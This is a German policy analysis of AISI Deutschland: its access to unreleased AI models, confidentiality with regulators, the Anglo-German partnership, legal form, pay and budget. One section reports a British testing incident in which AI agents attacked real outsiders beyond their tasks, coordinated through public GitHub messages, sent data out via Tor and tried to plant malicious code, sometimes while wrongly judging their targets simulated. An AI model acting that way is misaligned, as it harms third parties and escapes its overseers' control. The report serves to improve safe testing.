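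Open-weight models only partly make up for this. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that tested only open-weight models would therefore learn about a dangerous ability roughly half a year after it first appeared in a closed model.

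No law requires developers to give access to unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Germany could hardly pass such a law alone, because the EU has made the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models. A German law that forced American companies to hand over unreleased models would probably conflict with that.

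### What testers need

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate filters that block harmful requests or answers. If a filter stops the first command in a break-in test, the model scores zero, but the testers have only measured the filter, and someone may later find a way around it. Testers therefore want a version with reduced safeguards, to find out what the model can do, and the public version, to find out how hard it is to get the same help from it. According to the British institute's *Incident Report* on a testing accident in July 2026, developers let the institute switch off their cyber classifiers because it is a trusted partner.

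Testers also need time and information, but outside evaluators usually get little of either. They may miss a dangerous ability if they run out of time. They can also overrate one if they lack information, for example when they see only a model's final answer and don't notice that it copied the solution from a website.

The risks of an outside evaluation also depend on where the model runs. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held workshops on these risks and published a matrix that matches them to types of access (RUSI 2026). In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's servers and the testers send it tasks over a secure connection. This protects the model but exposes the tests, because the developer may be able to read everything that passes through. If German testers built a task around the real network plan of a waterworks, they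 would be sending details of its weaknesses to a company abroad.

Alternatively, the developer can give the institute a copy of the model. The test tasks then stay secret, but the institute has to guard files that foreign intelligence services want. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* lists theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model and its use as a weapon by adversaries among the dangers. Bitkom considers secure, powerful computers a precondition for getting models at all. It is unclear whether the BSI and the BNetzA have computers that a developer would accept.

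Confidentiality can extend to whether a model was tested at all. In January 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the British institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Members of the Bundestag will probably ask the same question, and a German minister who answers it fully may annoy the developers.

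### What a developer gains and risks

A developer gets skilled testers at no charge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The institute can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons that a company doesn't have. The developer can mention the government's tests when it presents the model.

In return, the developer risks a leak, an embarrassing result shortly before a launch, and a dispute with its own government, and its staff have to make time for each tester. Every additional institute adds to these risks and to the workload but brings less benefit, because a second team will find fewer new flaws than the first. AISI Deutschland therefore has to offer something that the British testers can't. That is probably the BSI's knowledge of German industry and infrastructure, which would let it test a model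 against systems that nobody else has tried.

### Britain's trouble with access

For years the British institute's access looked fairly secure. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first letting the British institute test it. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute until launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. At the time this could have been an isolated case, since OpenAI had recently let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

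On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had completed their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

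The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. A developer may finish a model only a few weeks before launch, so an interruption of that length can use up the whole testing period.

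Observers drew different lessons from the Mythos 5.1 episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on the British institute for more than two more years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worried about safety more generally, because the British institute has more capacity than the American one. If Brundage is right, withholding a model from the British institute also leaves the US government knowing less about it.

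The episode weakens Bitkom's argument that excellent research will persuade developers to share their models. The British institute had an excellent reputation but lost access for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its work. AISI Deutschland probably needs good testers to get unreleased models, but that may not be enough.

### The regulators' powers

The German design adds a problem that Britain doesn't have, because both agencies behind the institute also enforce rules.

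The BNetzA's powers come from the KI-MIG, the German law that implements the AI Act. According to Bitkom (2026), the Bundestag was due to pass it on 11 June, three days after the National Security Council decided to create the institute. The law took effect on 29 July and made the BNetzA the market surveillance authority, the single point of contact and the complaints office. The BNetzA says it monitors AI systems in sensitive areas such as worker management, critical infrastructure and education. Within its remit, it also enforces transparency duties and the ban on certain AI practices. Other authorities remain responsible for AI in the sectors they already supervise, such as BaFin in finance.

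The BNetzA's powers under the AI Act mostly concern products, while the AI Office supervises the general-purpose models they are built on. Under Article 75, the AI Office can generally also supervise a product, such as a chatbot, that a developer builds on its own model. The BNetzA therefore has little direct power over the companies whose models the institute wants access to.

A national market surveillance authority's indirect power concerns developers more than its direct power. Article 88 of the AI Act reserves enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models to the Commission, but the authority can ask the Commission to act where this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and order the developer to reduce a risk or even withdraw the model from the market. The 2024 version of Article 75 also provides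 a narrower route. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

Pralle and colleagues say developers could be put off sharing models with the institute in confidence, because the BNetzA might use what it learned to ask the Commission for an investigation. The BSI's own enforcement powers raise a similar worry.

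The institute can't easily reassure developers, because one of the agencies or ministries has to sign any agreement for it, and a developer's information would then be in the files of a body with other duties. That body could promise that only the test team will read the information, but if this is only an internal rule, a later head could change it.

This fear is plausible but easy to exaggerate. The BNetzA can only make a request, and the Commission decides what to do with it. The developer of a model with systemic risk already has to assess that risk and deal with the AI Office, so the institute's findings would matter mainly where they contradicted the developer's own. Anthropic also talked to the BSI about Mythos in April despite the agency's enforcement powers, and in September the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks. Neither case shows that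 a company would give a regulator access to an unreleased model, because a developer gives up little by talking and ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American developer lets AISI Deutschland test a model three weeks before its release, under an agreement with the BSI. The testers give the model a copy of the software that controls the pumps in 300 German waterworks. In four of ten runs, the model finds a previously unknown flaw and writes a working attack that exploits it.

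The testers have learned that the software has a flaw and that the model can find such flaws. The flaw is fairly easy to deal with. The BSI can report it to the manufacturer without mentioning the model, the manufacturer fixes the software, and the waterworks install the fix. The model's ability is a much bigger problem, because the model will find other flaws in other software, and only the developer can strengthen its safeguards before the release.

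Several bodies might want to know about this ability:

| Body | Would it learn of the ability? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, from the testers | Strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or carry on |
| BSI's security departments | Probably, unless the agreement forbids it | Warn the waterworks and help them prepare |
| BNetzA's market surveillance | Only if colleagues at the institute pass it on | Examine products that use the model, or ask the Commission to act |
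| AI Office | From the developer, the BNetzA or the institute | Demand information, evaluate the model and order changes |
| Chancellery and National Security Council | Through a situation assessment or an urgent report | Ask the developer or the American government for a delay |

Timing limits most of these options. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would probably have more power after the release, when attackers might also be using the model, than in the three weeks before it.

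In one bad outcome, the developer would acknowledge the finding but still release the model on schedule. The BNetzA would never hear of the finding, the AI Office would read a milder version in the developer's documents, and the Chancellery would learn of it from a routine assessment two months later. The institute would have kept its promise of confidentiality, but the waterworks would still be exposed to the next flaw.

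Or a BNetzA official who works for the institute might mention the result to a colleague in market surveillance. The BNetzA would ask the Commission to act, and the developer would receive a formal demand for documents. This might lead to enforcement, but the developer would probably not give Germany access to another model, and its competitors would soon learn why.

### Sharing only general findings

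Pralle and colleagues suggest preventing the second outcome by having the institute share only general findings about frontier AI with the BSI and the BNetzA, and withhold confidential information about individual developers that the agencies could use for regulation. This is barely possible in the first phase, because the people who run the tests work for those two agencies. The arrangement would suit an independent body better, such as the GmbH that Pralle and colleagues favour.

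In the waterworks case, the institute might report that frontier models can now find unknown flaws in pump controls. This would be enough for the BSI to advise waterworks to disconnect their pumps from the internet. But only a few companies build frontier models, and if one of them has announced a launch for the same month, specialists will guess which model the institute means. The institute could wait until a second company's model has the same ability, though that might take months. The Commission also can't act on a general finding, because it can't order changes to a model without knowing which one is dangerous.

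Wählisch worries about this kind of result, in which an institute produces impressive research and nobody changes anything. The British experience partly answers that worry, since developers have an interest in fixing the flaws the institute reports even though it can't force them to. But a company would rather hear about a flaw it can fix in an afternoon than one that would delay its launch by two months. The worry is therefore strongest for the most serious findings, which are the main reason for having an institute.

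### From finding to action

Wählisch wants Germany to settle in advance what happens after the institute finds a serious threat. The government would have to decide which authority can demand corrections, when the BSI, the BNetzA or the AI Office must be involved, and when to inform the public. Without a formal procedure, officials would have to work this out during an emergency, perhaps a few days before the model's release.

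This demand conflicts with the proposal from Pralle and colleagues, who want to keep confidential findings from the regulators that the formal route would lead to. The two could be compatible if the route were narrow and the developer knew about it beforehand. An agreement could keep ordinary findings confidential and list a few results that would end confidentiality, such as a repeatable attack on software that runs critical infrastructure. In the waterworks case, the developer might get five days to propose a remedy before the institute informed the Chancellery and the AI Office.

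Some developers would refuse to sign, and the institute would lose access to their models. But Pralle and colleagues also argue that developers dislike uncertainty about what the institute may become. A written threshold would remove much of that uncertainty, whereas a general promise of confidentiality might not hold after the first frightening result.

Wählisch also wants to measure the institute's success by the changes it causes. The institute would record whether a company altered its model, an authority prevented an incident, operators of critical infrastructure improved their defences, or others adopted its testing tools. Where details must stay secret, it could publish totals and anonymous case studies.

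This is a better measure than the number of reports, but it overlooks thorough tests that find nothing alarming, which change nothing but still give the government useful information. An institute judged only by changes would have a reason to choose tests that models are likely to fail. It could avoid this by reporting what became of its serious findings. The Bundestag would learn a lot from a sentence such as "of nine serious findings, developers fixed five, disputed one and left three alone", which names no company.

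### The testing accident of July 2026

Developers also have to consider how an institute's tests of their models might affect other people. The attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project was the most serious part of the British accident of July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing imitation network with a new one. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

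Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would behave this way in a fresh test.

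The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real harm. This was partly luck, because a human reviewer rejected the malicious code, which no technical barrier would have stopped.

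Supervision had failed at several points. The institute had no dedicated system for monitoring tests as they ran. It had given agents internet access so they could download tools. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an incorrectly written task also led the agent to treat going beyond the permitted scope as the only way to succeed. But faulty tasks can't fully explain the violations, because agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

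The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had restricted internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests.

The institute's researchers also investigated why the model had behaved as it did by rebuilding the situation as a simulation and running the model in it again (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced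 in Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is particularly relevant to the BNetzA's work on loss of control, because testers who dismissed every escape attempt in which the model mentioned a simulation might dismiss the most important ones.

A new institute can adopt the British changes before its first dangerous test. It should keep test networks closed unless someone has justified opening them, and monitor each run with a system that can stop it immediately. A second person should check that each task has a permitted solution. Wählisch adds that Germany needs an independent process for reviewing serious incidents. The British institute planned such a review with METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The BSI would probably be good at the monitoring,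 which is close to its normal work of detecting intruders.

A model tested on a closed network may look weaker than it would be in the hands of real attackers, who have internet access. The British institute is therefore building finer controls. These might, for instance, let an agent download programs from an approved list but not send messages to anyone. AISI (2026) concludes that even with such controls, a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

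Anthropic has since required outside testers to take some of these precautions. They must commit to new rules, including hardened test environments without internet access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A German institute that can't meet such rules might not get access to a model, even if its researchers are very good.

Disclosing the accident does not seem to have damaged the British institute's relationship with OpenAI, which thanked it for sharing the details and said it looked forward to working together again. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the institute's report, but no public evidence connects the two events. AISI Deutschland should be equally open, since a developer that learned of an accident from a newspaper would have much more reason to end the cooperation.

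### Britain, France and the AI Office

Pralle and colleagues write that until the German institute has built its own capacity, Germany's ability to anticipate risks will depend substantially on what foreign partners are willing to share.

On 30 June 2026, three weeks after the Council's decision, Britain and Germany published the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, available from the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce. It commits both countries to share best practice on evaluation, keep in close contact, align their research priorities and exchange knowledge and expertise between their teams. It does not mention access to models, but the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share model access as well as research.

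The German government followed this with an agreement with France on 17 July. According to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026), the two countries want to cooperate on AI safety and development, are preparing some projects, and aim for a shared voice in the global AI market. The partnership sounds at least as much like industrial policy as model testing. France may still be a useful partner for the first phase, because INESIA also has to combine the work of separate agencies.

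In the British statement, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger stressed that the cooperation respects the AI Office's powers under the AI Act and leaves room for other partners. Pralle and colleagues worry that confidential information might reach the Commission through the BNetzA. The German institute could also pass it directly to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and already in contact with the institute. Exchanging test methods is harmless, but if the institute starts to exchange findings about particular models, developers will want to know which ones.

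Britain can easily share its methods and much of its software. Unpublished results are harder to share because the developer lent the model to the British institute and may have forbidden it to pass them on. Germany is also worse off whenever Britain loses access to models. During the 17 days in autumn when the US government wanted new models withheld from British testers, they would have had no new results to share with Germany. ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 might give Germany another source of results, though only for an older model.

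Germany would be in a stronger position if it had something to offer in return. In the waterworks case, German testers could build an imitation of the pump network, which the British institute couldn't easily do without the software and the BSI's knowledge of how the plants use it. They could send the imitation to London, where British testers would run the unreleased model on it and, if the developer agreed, report the score to Berlin. Germany would then learn how dangerous the model was for its own waterworks without needing direct access to the model.

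## Legal form, pay and money: the position in autumn 2026

In October 2026, as in July, the German government told parliament that it could not yet describe the institute's permanent form. In its answer, parliamentary paper (Drucksache) 21/8727, it said it had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or finances. It intended to build the institute up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a parliamentary news service notice dated 27 October.

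Ministries often negotiate for months before they call anything a concrete plan, so they may have been working on one at the time of the October answer. Until they agree, nobody can offer a leading researcher a permanent post at the institute or tell a developer which body will hold its confidential files in two years.

Hesse (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, summarises two further government answers to parliament, reported on 27 October. The BSI had still not tested Claude Mythos itself, more than six months after the model's announcement. It had investigated an incident in July in which an OpenAI test model reportedly left its laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. So the BSI can investigate an incident with its present staff, but it was no closer to the kind of test Britain had published in the spring.

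### The institute in the 2027 budget

The 2027 federal budget was the first that the government could draw up with the institute in mind. On 8 September, eight days after the institute's launch in Berlin, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger presented the digital ministry's (BMDS) draft budget to the Bundestag. He put it at about €1.44 billion, plus about €3.75 billion from a special fund (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung zum Haushaltsgesetz 2027*). On AI, he talked about industrial applications and data centres and did not mention the institute.

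In November the budget committee raised the ministry's own budget to €1.52 billion, €72.04 million more than the government had proposed, according to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026). The ministry has many other projects, so the size of the increase is no evidence that the money is for the institute, even though it is close to what Bitkom wants the institute to receive each year.

It is unclear whether the institute has its own budget line for 2027. It may not need one in its first phase, because the BSI and the BNetzA continue to pay the officials who work for it. Those costs would then be split between the budgets of the interior ministry, which funds the BSI, and the economics ministry, which funds the BNetzA. The digital ministry could pay for shared equipment from its own budget. To find out what the institute costs, a member of the Bundestag would have to ask how many hours officials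 at the two agencies spend on it.

This works for a small institute but not for a large one. An annual budget of €75 million would be about 5 per cent of the digital ministry's own budget for 2027, too much to find by moving a few posts around. The government normally settles its draft budget in the summer before the budget year, so if the second phase is to have substantial money of its own in 2028, the ministries need to agree on its size by about the middle of 2027. Otherwise they would need a supplementary budget or money that another project has not used.

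The special fund is much larger than the ministry's regular budget, which makes it a tempting alternative, but it is debt-financed, temporary and intended for investment. A computing centre might qualify, but salaries are a poor fit, and a testing institute most needs long-term funding for salaries. Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) criticises the government more generally for paying for central digital projects from the special fund over long periods, with no prospect so far of moving them permanently into the core budget.

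### The 250 million euros for secure AI

Headlines on 27 October reported €250 million for secure AI, the same day as the news about the institute's missing plans. That money is for a framework contract on "secure and sovereign AI platform services", which Hesse lists at up to €250 million, separately from the institute's expansion.

In a framework contract, a public buyer agrees terms and a maximum value with suppliers in advance, then places orders as authorities need them. The €250 million is that maximum, and orders may never reach it. The money would buy AI services, whereas the institute tests AI models. The institute could conceivably order through the contract too, for instance to rent a platform for running open-weight models, but there is no sign that any of the €250 million is meant for it.

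### What Britain spends

Most German proposals use the British institute as their benchmark. It has £66 million a year, which Bitkom converts to more than €76 million, and over 250 employees. That is about €300,000 per employee, but the average salary must be much lower because the money also covers offices, equipment and outside research.

The British institute also has priority access to the state's computing resources, which Pralle and colleagues mention alongside the £66 million. Their wording suggests that this access comes on top of the budget. If so, a German institute with the same sum would be worse off, because it would have to rent or buy its own computing power.

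Political support as well as money helped Britain recruit. According to Bitkom, the British team attracted leading researchers, including people from the big AI companies, within its first eleven weeks, and the Prime Minister of the day personally helped to persuade them. Bitkom wants the same commitment from the top of the German government. It also recommends first hiring a technical director with an international reputation, then a founding team whom this person can attract, then everyone else. AISI Deutschland has instead started with existing officials.

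### The pay rule

A collective agreement sets pay by job grade for most of Germany's federal employees, and a statute sets pay for its civil servants. A specialist with a master's degree usually starts in grade 13 of the agreement, at roughly €60,000 a year. The highest ordinary grade, 15, reaches about €100,000 after many years. Authorities can add modest allowances for scarce skills.

In recent years the British institute has advertised technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, or about €75,000 to €167,000 at the exchange rate Bitkom uses. This pay consists of an ordinary civil service salary plus an allowance for technical talent. So a good mid-career researcher might earn 50% more in London than in a German authority. Leading AI companies can pay several times as much as either.

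The gap is probably growing. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by Rise, a payroll company, which found that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. One company's figures are weak evidence for the whole market, but a rise is plausible because there are so few of these specialists.

Under the *Besserstellungsverbot* (literally "ban on better treatment"), bodies that depend on federal money may not pay their staff more than comparable federal employees, even if those bodies are outside the ordinary administration. Without this rule, any ministry could found a company, move a department into it and raise everyone's salary at the taxpayer's expense.

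Suppose the institute were already a company and wanted to hire a researcher who earns €160,000 in London and would come to Berlin for €140,000. The company would first have to work out what a federal authority would pay someone in a comparable job. If that is €95,000, it couldn't offer €140,000 without applying for an exception. Officials who have never met the candidate would then decide whether the reasons are compelling enough. The researcher may accept another job before they agree.

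The word "comparable" leaves some room for interpretation, because hardly any federal employee does this kind of work. But if a body interpreted it too loosely, its auditors would object.

Bitkom wants the institute to be able to pay above the agreed scales, but expects the mission, the technical quality and the freedom to work quickly to be the main attractions. This is realistic, since a German institute could not outbid the AI developers even if it matched Britain's salaries. People who accept a large pay cut to work for a government mostly do so because they think the work matters. Higher pay would reduce that cut, so more of them could consider the move, particularly those with children and rent to pay in Berlin.

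### A company on the pattern of SPRIND

Pralle and colleagues propose to solve the pay problem and a few others by making the institute a limited liability company (GmbH) owned entirely by the federal government. Bitkom wants the same, as KIRA did in 2025. Lawyers call this formal privatisation. The state keeps the task and all the shares, and only the organisation carrying it out takes a private legal form.

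The model for the institute is SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds inventions that are too risky for most investors. SPRIND is a federally owned limited company (GmbH) governed by the SPRIND Freedom Act (*SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz*) of 2023. Two of the Act's provisions matter most for the institute.

Section 5 lets SPRIND itself decide to pay more than the *Besserstellungsverbot* allows, where compelling reasons require it. The legislature argued that a company in a highly competitive field has to negotiate quickly and be able to make binding offers. With such a clause, the institute's director could record why the London researcher should be paid €140,000 and send the contract the same week. The director would still need compelling reasons, so couldn't use the clause to raise pay across a whole department.

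Section 3(2) of the SPRIND Act places 30 per cent of the company's annual federal allocation under self-administration (*Selbstbewirtschaftung*), an exception allowed by section 15(2) of the Federal Budget Code. The company can keep this money beyond the end of the year and move it between projects, as long as it stays within the approved purposes. The Bundestag normally approves federal spending one year at a time, and an authority generally loses what it has not spent by the end of December, unless the budget rules make the money transferable and the finance ministry releases it. This leads to hurried year-end purchases, known as *Dezemberfieber* ("December fever").

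With €75 million a year, the institute could treat 30%, or €22.5 million, in this way, and the other €52.5 million would follow the ordinary rules. Suppose it had set aside €12 million to rent computing time for testing a new model due in November, and the developer postponed the release until February. The institute could keep the money and run the tests in the new year. Under the ordinary rules, it might have to spend the money in December on something less useful and then do without it when the model arrived.

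If slow hiring had also left €15 million of the institute's salary budget unspent, it would have €27 million left over. It could carry over only €22.5 million of that and might lose the remaining €4.5 million.

Pralle and colleagues argue that this flexibility suits AI research because priorities can change within months or weeks. They are right about the pace, but SPRIND is only partly comparable. It passes much of its money on to other people's projects, which it can start, stop or delay, while a testing institute spends a large part of its budget on salaries, which it has to pay every month. Once all its posts are filled, the institute would probably have little left over in most years. It would benefit most from self-administration during the build-up, when nobody can predict how fast it will grow.

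### Which steps need a statute

A GmbH has none of these freedoms automatically. SPRIND, which the government founded as a company in 2019, worked for four years before its own law came into force. Bitkom therefore recommends founding the company soon by cabinet decision and passing a law afterwards for the exception on pay and, in the medium term, for access to classified information.

| Step | What it requires |
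|---|---|
| Enlarge the institute inside the BSI and the BNetzA | Decisions by the ministries, with posts and money in the annual budget |
| Found a federally owned GmbH | A cabinet decision, with money in the annual budget |
| Let the institute keep unspent money | A provision in the annual budget, or a law like SPRIND's |
| Let a GmbH decide on higher pay by itself | A law |
| Give a GmbH regular access to classified information | A law, in Bitkom's view |
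| Found an independent federal authority | A law |

The two-step route has a weakness. If the government founded the company in early 2027 and the Bundestag took another year or two to pass the law, the institute would have to recruit its director and founding team, on whom everything else depends, under the old pay rule. The finance ministry could grant individual exceptions in the meantime. Applying for them might be bearable for a dozen people, if someone senior made sure the applications weren't left waiting for three months.

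The Federal Budget Code also allows the state to own a company only if the state has an important interest in doing so and no other way would achieve its purpose better and more cheaply. A GmbH that paid the same salaries as an authority would have some difficulty meeting this test. The case for the company therefore depends heavily on the law that is supposed to follow it.

### A public-law body or a unit in the BSI

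The British example complicates the argument for making the German institute a company. German advocates of a company admire the British institute's pay and speed, but it is part of a government department and hired people from leading AI companies within weeks without a private legal form. Bitkom itself describes it as a kind of technology start-up inside a ministry.

Britain allowed departures from normal civil service pay. Germany could in principle give a public authority the same permission, and the Bundestag could write rules like SPRIND's into the law that founds it. The federal government has already extended self-administration to research institutions outside the universities to make them more competitive internationally, so this approach is not reserved for SPRIND. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public-law structure could achieve comparable arrangements.

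An exception allowing higher pay would probably be harder to get for an authority than for a company. An exception for one company affects only that company, but higher pay at one authority would give every other authority that is short of programmers a reason to ask for the same. The BSI also needs specialists who could earn more elsewhere, and its president might reasonably ask why the exception should apply only to the institute.

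A unit inside the BSI would be the quickest solution. It would need no founding law, and the BSI already has secure buildings, staff with security clearance and practice in handling classified information, all of which a new company would have to build up. This is a considerable advantage for tests that draw on secret knowledge about German infrastructure. But the unit would be subject to the BSI's pay scales and hiring procedures, and developers would still worry about sharing secrets with an enforcement agency. The BNetzA's work on loss of control would also have to move to the unit or stay outside it.

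Existing staff may prefer a unit, too. A civil servant at the BSI has a job for life and a state pension. To work for a GmbH, they would have to accept a secondment or give up that status, and they might then earn €50,000 less than a new colleague doing similar work. SPRIND hardly faced this problem because it was built largely from new staff. AISI Deutschland consists entirely of people from two authorities, so it could lose some of the experience it has been gathering since August if its legal form changed.

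Despite these drawbacks, a company is probably the best legal form for an institute of 150 or 250 people that has to recruit abroad. For an institute of 30, mostly on loan from the BSI, founding a company would take up much of the management's first year and bring few benefits.

### Who controls a state-owned company

Ministers would still have firm legal control of the institute if it took a private legal form. Such democratic control is especially important for a body that works on national security. Pralle and colleagues explain that the federal government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the managing director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. It could also adapt the company's articles of association to its needs.

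These powers address one worry, but ministers who can instruct the director could also hold back an embarrassing result. The institute's independence would have to come from its articles of association or the law, not from its status as a GmbH. A clause could, for example, let the government choose what the institute tests but bar it from altering the findings, or from blocking their publication except for reasons of secrecy. Such a clause could make Wählisch's demand for the freedom to publish inconvenient results binding, whether the institute is a company or an authority.

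Parliament's control would be less direct, but the Bundestag would still vote on the institute's money each year and could question the government about the institute. Making the institute a company would not rule out such questions, since the Federal Constitutional Court decided in 2017 that the government had to answer members' questions about Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway company. Federal auditors can also examine how a state-owned company spends public money.

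But a company may receive its budget as a single grant, whereas an authority's budget would have many separate lines for staff, travel and equipment. Self-administration loosens the annual check further. In the example, members could not be sure in which year the institute would spend €22.5 million of the €75 million. That seems acceptable if the institute reports afterwards what it did with the money. It would be harder to accept if most of its results were also secret, because parliament would then see neither the details of the spending nor much of what it had paid for.

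The October answers suggest that the government is unlikely to publish more soon. According to Hesse, the government plans no separate report on the overall risks of generative AI and refers instead to its continuous monitoring and to existing European rules. The institute's internal assessments could still reach the Chancellery, but members of the Bundestag would have no regular document to help them judge whether the institute was worth expanding.

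### How much money

According to Pralle and colleagues, most of the German proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year. The upper figure comes from Bitkom, which wants at least €100 million in total for the first two years, then a long-term guarantee of at least €75 million a year. The lower annual sum at the start makes sense for an institute that still has to hire its staff.

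The table compares the proposals with the British budget. The last column assumes that Germany would spend as much per employee as Britain does, about €300,000.

| Budget | Average per year | 30 per cent share | Employees at the British rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower proposal | €60 million | €18 million | about 200 |
| Bitkom, first two years | €50 million | €15 million | about 165 |
| Bitkom, afterwards | €75 million | €22.5 million | about 250 |
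| British institute | €76 million | does not apply | over 250 |

All the proposals would produce a large institute by international standards; the American centre has $10 million a year. The figures of €60 million and €75 million seem intended to put Germany in the same class as Britain. Neither seems to be based on a calculation of what Germany in particular needs to test, and an institute that left some work to its British and French partners could manage with less.

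Unusually for a lobby group asking for public money, Bitkom wants the government to release the funds in stages, and only if the institute has found outstanding staff with a technical and scientific reputation. A new body with a full budget and empty posts is under pressure to hire whoever is available, and mediocre early appointments are hard to undo because they put off better candidates.

The condition could also make it harder to hire the researchers it requires. A leading researcher will want to know before signing how much computing power the institute has and how many colleagues it can pay. If the money arrives only after enough such researchers have signed, the first candidates have to sign without knowing whether it will come. Bitkom's plan reduces the problem, because the government would reserve the €100 million from the start and hold back only the payment. The director and a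 small founding team would still need a budget that does not depend on further hiring.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as outstanding. Officials at the digital ministry are not well placed to compare machine-learning specialists, so they might rely on publications and famous former employers. That would favour academics over, say, a self-taught red-teamer who is good at breaking safeguards. A small panel of researchers, perhaps including someone from the British institute, could judge better.

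Staged payment also fits badly with annual budgets. Suppose the Bundestag provided €50 million for the first year, and the institute hired carefully, as Bitkom asked, and so spent only €20 million. A rule like SPRIND's would let it carry over 30 per cent of the allocation, or €15 million, but it could lose the other €15 million. To make the condition work, the Bundestag would have to let the institute carry over a larger share during the build-up, perhaps all unspent money for the first two years, and return to 30 per cent once the institute had most of its staff.
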